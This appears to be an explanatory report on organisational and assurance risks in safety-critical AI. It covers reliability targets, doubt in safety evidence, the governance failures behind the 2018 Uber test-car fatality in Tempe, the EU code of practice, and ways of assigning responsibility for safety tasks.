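# Organisational and assurance risks in safety-critical AI: governance, roles, competence and independent checking

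## What organisational risk means for a safety-critical AI system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or damage the environment. Examples include railway signalling, aircraft flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems and infusion pumps. Engineers have put computers into such systems for decades and have settled on a routine. They work out what could cause harm, set a limit on how often it may happen, build the system to meet that limit, check the result, and keep checking while the system is in use.

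People carry out every step of that routine, inside organisations that have managers, suppliers, budgets and deadlines. Organisational risk is the chance that the way people and duties are arranged, rather than a technical fault alone, lets a hazard through. A safeguard can work on the test bench and still fail in service because its specification left out fog, or because nobody was responsible for noticing that the software had changed.

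### A driverless freight train, from hazard to daily running

Driverless metros have run for decades, but on closed track and often behind platform doors, so their designers can neglect unexpected obstacles. Cars, cattle, fallen trees and people can all get onto an ordinary railway line. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) sets out a system that watches for obstacles on such a line in place of a driver. Cameras on a freight train running at up to 120 km/h feed software that reports either an obstacle or a clear track. The train's control unit acts on the report with nobody aboard to correct it.

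The work starts with hazard analysis. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) uses the standard definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For the train, the most important hazard is a report of "no obstacle" when something is on the track, because a false alarm only stops the train.

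Somebody must then decide how often the dangerous error may happen. Gleirscher and colleagues chose a limit of one error per ten million hours of operation, reasoning that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. That limit corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 3, on a scale from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be, with 4 the strictest. The middle column below gives the railway figures from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), and the right-hand column converts them into years of continuous operation.

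| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour, per function | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

Each function has its own grade, so one train can have several grades. On the Copenhagen Metro, speed control is SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3. For functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the general standard IEC 61508 bases the grade on the probability of failure per demand instead. SIL 2 then means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

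The specification makes "report obstacles" precise enough to build and test by stating how far ahead the system must detect an obstacle, how large the obstacle is, and in what light and weather. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from the available performance data that a single camera unit relying on a neural network could not reach SIL 3, so they gave each unit two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A voting device reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. Three of these two-channel units feed a further voter.

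Verification means checking that each product of development meets its specification. Validation means checking that the finished system does what its users and safety require. Suppose the specification covers every object taller than half a metre and the detector finds them all. The detector passes verification, but the system fails validation if people sometimes lie on the track. In a safety assessment, someone outside the project team judges whether the system has achieved the required safety. The assessor usually works from a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence.

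Organisational risk continues after the train enters service. Lenses get dirty, trees grow, a supplier changes a camera, and developers retrain the network. The IET working group wants configuration control, meaning a reliable record of exactly what is running, to cover the data and development tools as well as the hardware and software. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an earlier approval still applies to the train as it now runs.

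### Why machine learning leans harder on the organisation

Conventional railway software depends on tracing requirements through to code. Under the European standard EN 50716, developers break system requirements down into software requirements, then into an architecture, then into components, and they verify each stage against the one before it, so a checker can start from a rule about braking and find the code that implements it.

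Machine learning breaks the link between requirements and software components, because the system's behaviour comes from data. In April 2026, CENELEC, the European body for electrotechnical standards, circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 that addresses this. According to the draft, on iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* page, developers of a trained system do not decompose requirements in a way that leads to particular components, and the training data probably represent the possible inputs incompletely. It is therefore hard to show how much of the system's behaviour the tests have covered. Static analysis, which examines program code without running it, cannot fill the gap, because nobody can read the structure of the trained software. The draft lists these problems, along with validating what the algorithm has learned and guarding against inputs crafted to fool it, as ones that neither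 existing techniques nor those now in development will solve with any confidence. The conventional code around the network, including the training algorithm, still has to follow the usual rules. Publication of the amendment is planned for April 2027.

People have to judge what the code no longer shows. Different people choose the training images, label them and decide that there are enough pictures of snow. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) examine a driverless regional train from the German research project safe.trAIn. They break each worry about the AI down into requirements that a checker can mark as met or not met. For the worry "poor model design choice", their sample requirement is that a set number of independent experts has reviewed and approved the reasons for the design. Part of the evidence about the product is therefore a record of who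 met and what they agreed. They also warn that a numerical threshold for one component can give false confidence about the whole train, and they ask safety, AI and railway experts to judge the evidence together.

Such teams at first had little guidance from safety standards. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), a paper from the same project, found none that described how to develop safety-critical machine learning. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom wrote in September 2026 that railways still use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical.

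### What a small doubt costs

The case for taking organisations seriously can be set out in premises. A technical safeguard delivers the reduction in risk that its makers claim only if:

1. somebody specified the right behaviour for the real hazard;
2. the developers built what the specification describes;
3. competent people checked it, by methods able to find the faults that matter;
4. the operator installed the version they checked, for the use they checked it for;
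5. the people running it keep it in that condition, or have it checked again after a change.

Each condition depends on people and procedures. A test report or reliability figure is evidence about the product, but it cannot by itself establish that the testers tested the right thing or that the operator installed the version they tested. A badly specified safeguard may still do some good, but its reliability figure no longer holds.

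A monitor is a separate and usually simpler device that checks the main system's output as it runs. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes one for a locomotive in a shunting yard, where an AI system recognises trackside signs and the monitor checks each sign the AI reports. According to the paper, the monitor guards against false reports, but the designers need other measures for signs that the AI never reports.

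Now suppose a manufacturer claims that some such monitor cuts a hazard from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 100,000 a year, and suppose there is a 2% chance that the evidence for this is worthless. The expected rate is

0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002098

or about 2.1 in 10,000 a year. That is 21 times the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 2%.

The calculation assumes that either the evidence is sound and the claim is exactly right, or the evidence is worthless and the monitor neither stops hazards nor causes harm. The 2% is a degree of belief chosen for illustration, not a measurement. If the monitor still stopped nine hazards out of ten when the evidence was worthless, the expected rate would drop to about three times the claim. Under the original assumption, making the monitor ten times better would only reduce the expected rate from 2.1 to 2.0 in 10,000, while halving the doubt would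 nearly halve it. The doubt would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,000 to keep the expected rate within twice the original claim.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright derived the general rule in *Confidence* (2007). Let y be the claimed limit on the probability of failure per demand, and x the expert's doubt that the limit holds. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the claim is true and fails every time if it is false, so the overall probability of failure per demand is (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy. The monitor above must miss no more than 1 hazard in 1,000, so y is 0.001, and with x at 0.02 the result is 0.02098. If the hazard arises once in 100 years, the chance of a missed hazard in any year is the same 2.1 in 10,000. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made the point for catastrophes in general that an estimated probability is suspect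 when it is much smaller than the chance that the argument behind it contains a flaw.

Experts have doubts large enough to matter. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 experts a case study of a nuclear safety function and asked how likely it was to fail. Three were sceptical and gave very high failure rates. The rest were about 90% confident that the function met SIL 2 or better, but the average failure probability implied by their answers was 1 in 100, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 1, because the small chance of a bad system raised the average. The exercise was small, and the researchers used it mainly to support the shape of their curves.

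The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recount that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger reliability claim. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute the tenfold weaker requirement to doubts about the quality of the development process, so a weakness in how people had worked changed a figure in the plant's safety case. How large such doubts should be is mostly guesswork for now. Strigini (2023), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, suggested learning it from history, separately for each kind of system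 and claim.

### Testing the product and ignoring the company

An engineer may well object that if we test the monitor and count its failures, the organisation's structure doesn't matter. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put this objection bluntly in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*: "Why don't we just test the thing?"

The objection is strong for modest targets. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 4,602 consecutive failure-free demands support, with 99% confidence, a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, which is what the monitor needs. Similar statistical tests later supported the reduced figure for Sizewell B. Evidence about process is also weaker than it looks. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that judging a SIL from compliance with a standard lacks validation and calibration, and they suspect that a claim based on compliance alone should be reduced by more than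 one level.

But testing quickly becomes impractical as targets get stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the rule of thumb that after n hours without failure, if nothing else is known about the system, the odds of another n hours without failure are about even. Testing to an aircraft's limit of one critical failure in a billion hours would then take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. The freight train's limit is a hundred times looser, but 100 trains would still have to run day and night for over eleven years, and after every retraining of the network it would be unclear whether the earlier hours still count.

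The figure of 4,602 demands is also valid only if the test cases occur as often as they would in real use and whoever or whatever judges the tests is never wrong. Employees choose the cases and define a pass. Bishop and colleagues note that an assessor would not be certain of these assumptions, and that the effect of this doubt is hard to quantify.

Knowing how a system was designed and built can reduce the testing it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that if assessors are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure support a forecast of about 10n more. That confidence comes from examining the system's design and construction, but they argue that nobody can yet understand a trained network well enough to justify such confidence. They prefer to surround the network with simpler guards that are built and checked conventionally.

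Calculations about a product often depend on assumptions about how it was developed. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that their detector is certifiable today, with less than one dangerous error in ten million hours. Their fault analysis leaves out systematic faults in the voters, sensors and communication links because they require the developers of that software to work to SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level. They also need the two channels to fail independently, and propose a statistical test for this. Their conclusion may be sound, but it holds only if the developers actually met the SIL 4 requirements.

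Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both direct tests and evidence about the organisation. Its 2006 principles call for independent checks of the finished software, the design and production process, and the test programme. Asking for both seems right. Where testing can show whether a system meets its target, assessors should rely mainly on direct tests and use what they know about the organisation to judge how far to trust the results. For stricter targets, neither kind of evidence is enough alone.

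### Telling it apart from operator error and model failure

Suppose the freight train hits a snow-covered car at dusk. The model failed by classifying the car as part of the background, and a remote controller made an error by dismissing a warning about the camera ten minutes earlier. Organisational failures contributed to both. The project had gathered its training images in a single summer, no one was responsible for comparing them with winter conditions on the route, and controllers were getting so many false warnings that they dismissed them out of habit. A rough way to identify the organisational part is to imagine a more careful controller, or a network that recognises this particular car, and ask whether the next hazard of the same sort would still be missed.

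Engineers also distinguish component failure, where a part does not do its job, from system failure, where parts that each meet their requirements combine to cause an accident. Organisational risk covers both, since a company can let through a defective part as easily as a bad combination. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from failed verification. Investigators have traced them all to failures in an earlier step, the check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Such failures may in turn point to poor hazard analysis or wider organisational failure. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control function contributed to two fatal crashes because the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby do not count how many accidents had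 organisational roots, so this is more experienced judgement than measurement. The categories can also overlap in one event, as in the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car under automated control killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

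## Safety governance: who can stop an unsafe system

Safety governance determines who sets safety limits, who can stop work and who answers for those decisions. Safety management is the everyday work of finding and controlling hazards, and safety culture is what people in an organisation value and do by habit. All three were involved at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), whose test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. As part of safety management, ATG's managers occasionally checked videos of the operators who supervised the cars. Operators could report a colleague for using a phone, but whether they did so depended largely on culture. Governance covered the decision to put one operator in each car instead of two, and who could have refused it.

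Many transport companies write down their routines for managing safety as a safety management system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the four usual parts of such a system. Safety policy sets out methods, processes and organisational structure. Risk management involves deciding whether the organisation needs new controls or changes to existing ones. Safety assurance is the continuing check on whether the controls work, and safety promotion covers training and communication. A company can document all four parts without specifying who has the final say when the safety manager and the project manager disagree.

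### The working parts

Banking supervisors' definitions carry over quite easily to safety. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes control functions as those responsible for giving objective assessments independently of management. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes a board risk committee that advises on how much risk to take and oversees how senior managers carry out that strategy. Applied to injuries instead of financial losses, these definitions give six working parts of safety governance.

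A named executive is responsible for safety and must personally accept any remaining risk. The safety staff report to that executive or to the board, not to the manager whose project they may have to delay. They have enough people, money and access to information to check what the builders tell them. The organisation writes down its risk limits before anyone knows which projects those limits will delay. Someone has the authority to stop work without the project manager's agreement, and someone other than that manager decides when it restarts. An employee who disagrees with a decision can reach the board without going through the person they disagree with.

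Large internet companies already use limits agreed in advance, as part of what they call site reliability engineering. A service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers call this allowance the error budget, and when outages have used it up, the team delays new features. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, points out that senior managers can often override the limit, but that the custom makes this deliberately difficult and requires a written post-mortem. The paper argues that the budget works because leaders committed beforehand to value a reputation for reliability over the next launch. However, an outage hurts the company that causes it, while an injury to a stranger may not. The paper accepts that where a company's interests conflict with safety,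 the commitment has to come from outside, for instance from regulation.

The route for dissent is the easiest part of safety governance to fake. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures colder than the rockets were built for. They were free to speak, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that rising interest rates could sharply reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The department then changed core assumptions in the risk model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss.

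Appointing an official critic does not solve this either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when teammates saw the dissent as a formality. They say a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. They also list safety reviews without veto power as one way AI companies let growth override caution, but they do not count how many companies do this.

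### Tempe, second by second

The car was a Volvo XC90 that ATG had fitted with its own experimental driving system. At 9:58 p.m. it was driving itself on a regular test route, with one operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The table combines the car's recorded data with the video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
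|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The laser sensor picks her up as an unknown object, and the software assumes she is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and the predicted path between standing still and driving along the next lane |
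| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | She is a bicycle fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| about 1 | – | The operator looks up |
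| 0.2 | 40.5 | The one-second hold ends, an alarm sounds and the software starts a plan for a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | The operator brakes |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software could not predict her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no built-in assumption that people cross between junctions. It could predict such a crossing only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

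The delay in braking was deliberate. ATG's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so they defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, to check whether the hazard was real. The car then braked if braking within those limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

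A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the one-second wait did less harm than the limits. If the software had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact and kept to its limits, the car would still have reached the pedestrian's position at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking would have built up so slowly. After the crash, ATG raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20. With the new limit, the same calculation gives a speed of about 23 mph.

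The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to react.

### Decisions made before the drive

The Volvo had factory-fitted forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. ATG and Volvo had arranged for both to switch off whenever ATG's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo rated the pedestrian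 function only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

Until autumn 2017, ATG put two people in every car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a simplified tablet for the recording. The company told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and there was no second person in the car to notice if the driver used a phone.

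Cameras inside the cars filmed the operators, and the company banned phones. But supervisors said they rarely watched the videos, and ATG could not document how often anyone had. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the month before the crash, ATG's checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had watched videos of the operator involved in the crash.

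ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads, and no formal safety plan with assigned responsibilities. The head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management, so the same person was responsible for both running the test programme and restraining it.

### What each part of governance might have caught

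The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors, all consequences of an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails). The investigators did not match each failure to a part of governance, so most of the links in this table are inferences.

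| Failure | Part of governance that should have caught it | Does the NTSB report make the link? |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not expect people to cross between junctions | Safety staff who review hazards separately from the developers | In part. NTSB found that ATG had not adequately managed a foreseeable risk; the role of separate staff is an inference |
| The car would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Written risk limits, approved outside the development team | Inference. NTSB found only that the design increased the risk |
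| Volvo's warning and braking functions were off | An accountable executive who must approve the loss of any safeguard, and authority to stop testing until there is a replacement | Inference. NTSB found that ATG had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it |
| One operator did the work of two | An accountable executive, and resources for a second operator | Inference, based partly on the company's wish to run more cars |
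| Nobody noticed the operator's phone use | Safety staff with time to review the videos | Yes. NTSB tied the weak oversight to missing safety staff and procedures; the point about time is an inference |
| ATG did not carry out its own drug-testing policy | An accountable executive who enforces policy | Yes, as a sign of poor safety culture, but NTSB ruled out impairment of the operator as a factor in the crash |

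The first failure is the hardest to excuse as bad luck, because ATG's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. ATG trained its operators to handle jaywalkers, using motorised dummies, while another part of the company built software that did not account for them. A safety department responsible for the whole system would have had good reason to compare the training with the software, although nobody can show that it would have done so.

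The same caution applies to the other rows. A safety manager might have accepted the tablet as a fair replacement for the second operator, or the engineers' account of the radar problem. But after the crash, ATG changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, and by December 2018, nine months later, it had the Volvo functions running alongside its own. The conflict was therefore solvable, and someone with the power to delay testing until the engineers had solved it could have made a difference.

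Nobody outside ATG had to approve the tests either. Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing a car with a person inside. Developers could send the federal road safety regulator a report on their own safety, but they did not have to, and the regulator did not assess the reports it received. Arizona's governor could stop ATG's testing, and did so eight days after the crash. NTSB (2019) made six recommendations in its letters of 11 December 2019, only one of them to ATG. The others went to the regulator, the state of Arizona and the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and mostly concerned requiring developers to submit safety plans and having experts assess those plans before testing begins.

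### What the company changed

ATG stopped all its road testing the day after the crash and commissioned an outside review. Testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph. Each car carried two operators again, and a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for the possibility of jaywalking, and braked immediately in an emergency, even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. ATG simulated the crash with the new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

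The company also set up a safety department, separate from the development and testing teams, under people with long experience in safety management. It moved operator training and operational safety from operations into that department. It also began building a safety management system, which it expected to take four to five years. NTSB judged that these organisational changes might bring the most benefit in the long run, but wrote only that they began to address the deficiencies. Its single recommendation to ATG was to complete the safety management system.

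Under a new scheme called "concern reporting", any employee could raise a safety issue and request a suspension of testing. This is close to authority to stop work, but the decision still rests with whoever receives the request. Kroll and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive or argues the matter afresh each time. It is hard to tell from ATG's later record which changes worked, because ATG changed the software, staffing, speed and management all at once.

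### The EU code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets written expectations for the internal governance of companies that develop the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show by other suitable means that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations.

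A company that signs this chapter must write a framework for managing what the EU calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing that risk. It must also set out and justify tiered criteria for acceptable risk, and outline the safeguards each tier requires. Before releasing a model, the company fully assesses the risk, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses again. The company also commits to promoting a healthy risk culture.

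Rules like these would have required ATG to document, among other things, who was responsible for risk and how much risk the company would accept. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the AI evaluation organisation METR based mainly on the EU chapter, divides its part on risk responsibility into defining responsibilities, allocating appropriate resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. The code therefore clearly covers written limits and responsibility, and on METR's reading it also covers resources. But its list of what a framework must contain has no separate entry for who may halt a release, and a company could describe its responsibilities at length while leaving that vague. On dissent, the code leaves the EU's existing whistleblower law in place. The experts who led the drafting thought the law's protections were too limited and asked the EU's AI Office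 to open a dedicated channel for disclosures about AI.

Written frameworks also tend to be stronger on boards than on everything beneath them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the content of these documents, gives one developer 90% for having a board-level committee that makes the final decisions on risk, 0% for having any other body oversee those decisions, and 8% for culture. The company's practice may be better or worse than its framework. Still, a board committee can only rule on the risks that reach it, and this developer's framework contained little on how they would.

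### Whether "inadequate safety culture" explains anything

A sceptic could say that investigators always find a poor safety culture after a fatal crash because they know the outcome. The Tempe report gives this complaint some support. NTSB wrote that the inadequate culture was "exhibited by" the lack of risk assessment, of oversight and of people with a background in safety management. It then described the weak risk assessment and oversight as consequences of that culture. Citing the culture adds nothing if the evidence for it is the same failings it is supposed to explain. The skipped drug tests have the same problem, since they counted as evidence of a bad culture although NTSB ruled out operator impairment as a factor in the crash.

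A director who judged safety by ATG's earlier accident record would also have seen little reason to intervene. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck a bent post in one and a parked car in another, and pedestrians vandalised it in the remaining two.

The facts behind the label are better supported than the label itself. In February 2018, before the crash, an outside inspector could have established that ATG had no safety manager, that one operator was doing two jobs, that supervisors seldom watched the videos and that Volvo's emergency braking was off. NTSB judged ATG against a four-part safety management system drawn from established aviation practice, not a standard invented to fit the accident. It is still unknown how many other companies testing automated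 cars would have failed the same inspection without killing anyone, and a single investigation cannot establish that.

Kroll and colleagues also object to the word "culture". Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn against treating it like an operating system that a company can install. A culture may make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. On this view, ATG's new policies and training could not amount to a safety culture by themselves. Its decision to keep its cars off the road for nine months is better evidence of a change, though the company had little choice after the death.

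Kroll and colleagues' method has the same weakness as NTSB's. They draw most of their lessons from disasters, and they write that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the technology industry. If so, most companies with those preconditions have not had a disaster, and finding them in one company does little to predict whether it will be next. A fair test would grade many companies in advance on things an inspector can see, such as whether the safety staff have ever stopped a release and what happened to them afterwards, and then count the accidents. Neither NTSB nor Kroll and colleagues offer such a comparison. Without one, "ATG had one operator and nobody checking the videos" is a more useful finding than "ATG had an inadequate safety culture", because another company can check whether the same is true of its own cars.

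## Role clarity: who is responsible for which safety task

A company can name an executive who answers for safety and still leave a safety task undone because nobody below that executive knew the task was theirs. The word "responsible" adds to the confusion because it can mean that someone has a duty, caused an outcome, owes compensation or ought to explain their actions, and a person may be responsible in one of these senses but not the others.

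### Four meanings of "responsible"

In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues adapt a distinction by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to AI that can hurt people. One of their examples is a program for doctors who treat type 2 diabetes. It reads the patient's recent test results during a consultation and predicts whether the risk of a complication, such as a heart attack within six months, is high or low. It does not recommend treatment, and the doctor may disagree with its prediction. Suppose it predicts a low risk for a man whose records have gaps, the doctor leaves his treatment unchanged, and he has a heart attack.

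Role responsibility means the duties a person or body has because of their position. The doctor had a duty of care, the developer had to train and test the program, and clinic staff had to keep the records. They had these duties before the heart attack and would have had them without it.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. A wrong prediction can contribute, and so can a clinic's failure to record a blood test. Software can be responsible only in this sense, because it has no agency and nobody can sensibly ask it to justify itself.

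Legal responsibility means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. It might fall on the doctor, the hospital or the developer. Where liability depends on fault, people who carefully followed good practice have a defence. Engineers do not yet agree on what good practice is for machine learning, so a developer needs a strong record of what it did to reduce the risk.

Ryan and colleagues consider people morally responsible for something if it is fair to ask them to justify it. This is milder than the usual sense of moral responsibility, which often means deserving praise or blame. A developer asked about a known weakness might have a good answer, for instance that it had reduced the weakness as far as it could and told doctors about what remained. They prefer the milder sense partly because safety engineers rely on colleagues to report problems without fear of blame.

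Role responsibility is the only one of the four that an organisation can settle in advance, by deciding who does what. Courts and investigators usually work out the others after something has gone wrong.

### Gaps, many hands and the blamed operator

The simplest failure is a safety task that is assigned to nobody. Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for a narrower problem, in which an AI system contributes to harm but it is hard to hold its developer or manufacturer responsible. This is because nobody can fully predict how a trained system will behave or define every condition it will meet. The two problems often occur together. For example, if nobody was assigned to check the diabetes program on patients with incomplete records, nobody can later explain why the check was missed.

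Munch, Mainz and Bjerring have argued that such a gap can be welcome, since it spares individuals unfair blame and the burden of deciding. Ryan and colleagues disagree, and want to close gaps so that engineers can learn from mistakes and people are not blamed unfairly. Their view seems better for safety work, because an angry relative or a prosecutor can still pick someone to blame when duties are vague.

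In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a large organisation's decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Some people therefore escape blame they deserve, while others are blamed unfairly. When Ryan and colleagues set out the responsibilities behind the Tempe crash, they could attribute the weak risk assessment only to ATG as a whole, because the accident report named no individuals. Adding people to the task would not have helped, because someone has to be responsible for combining the separate contributions and judging the result.

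An operator can be blamed for the failures of a system they could not control. Lawton and colleagues (2024) call such a person a "liability sink". For example, a doctor may be blamed for relying too much on the system if she follows a wrong prediction, or for ignoring a warning if she dismisses a correct one, even though she did not create the output and could not check it.

The Tempe case ended somewhat like this. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, the company settled with the victim's family without admitting liability, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her task, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But ATG's decisions had left more of the risk with her, and because Uber settled, no court ruled on its civil liability to the family.

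### The responsibility matrix

Project managers usually record who does what in a responsibility matrix, with tasks along one side and people or companies along the other. Each cell holds a letter. R (responsible) marks whoever gets the work done, and A (accountable) marks whoever answers for the result and decides whether it is acceptable. C (consulted) marks people who give advice beforehand, and I (informed) marks people who only need to know.

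The 61508 Association, a body for companies that use the general safety standard IEC 61508, publishes a template for industrial plants, *Functional Safety Roles & Responsibilities* (2022). It covers 26 activities, from choosing a safety strategy to running and maintaining the finished plant. The association reads A as "approves or accountable" and C as "contributor". These are its suggested entries for two early activities:

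| Party | Allocate the safety roles | Define the scope of the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Plant owner or operator | R | A |
| Owner's engineer | C | C |
| Main contractor | A | R |
| Plant and process subcontractors | I | I |
| Contractor's safety consultant | C | I |
| Safety system subcontractor | I | I |

The owner proposes how to divide the roles, and the contractor has to accept the division. The contractor drafts the scope, and the owner approves it. If a party does not exist on a project, its duties pass to the organisation it would have worked for. The template also lists what each party needs for the task and what it must deliver, which a grid of letters alone does not show.

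Ryan and colleagues still find matrices too coarse for AI. A matrix assigns large tasks, such as preparing a safety case, but it cannot show how a machine learning supply chain fits together and helps little with questions of liability. In a matrix for the diabetes program, "keep patient records" would have an R under clinic staff and "train the model" an R under the developer. The matrix would look complete because every task had an owner, but it would not show that the developer trains the model on records the staff keep for treating patients, or what follows if those records are faulty.

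The titles of the 26 activities in the association's template do not mention data, which is understandable because the template follows the 2010 edition of the standard. The association expects users to adapt the template, so an engineer could add a row for checking the training data, but she would first have to notice that it was missing.

### Drawing the chain of responsibility

To find missing tasks, Ryan and colleagues at the University of York draw diagrams built from statements of the form "actor A is responsible, in a stated sense, for occurrence O".

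1. List the actors. An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system. The label "1..N" marks a group of unnamed people, which is an early warning of many hands.
2. Write down the occurrences, meaning each actor's decisions, actions and omissions. An asterisk marks those of an AI system.
3. Add the resources that the occurrences produce or need, such as a database, a warning or a set of guidelines. Two actors who never meet may depend on the same resource.
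4. Connect the items with arrows. An arrow can mean that an actor is responsible for something, uses it, is subordinate to another actor, or has some looser association with it.
5. Go through the finished plan and ask how each occurrence or resource could fail. Guidewords such as "late", "missing", "insufficient" and "opposite" prompt the engineer, as they do in established methods of hazard analysis.
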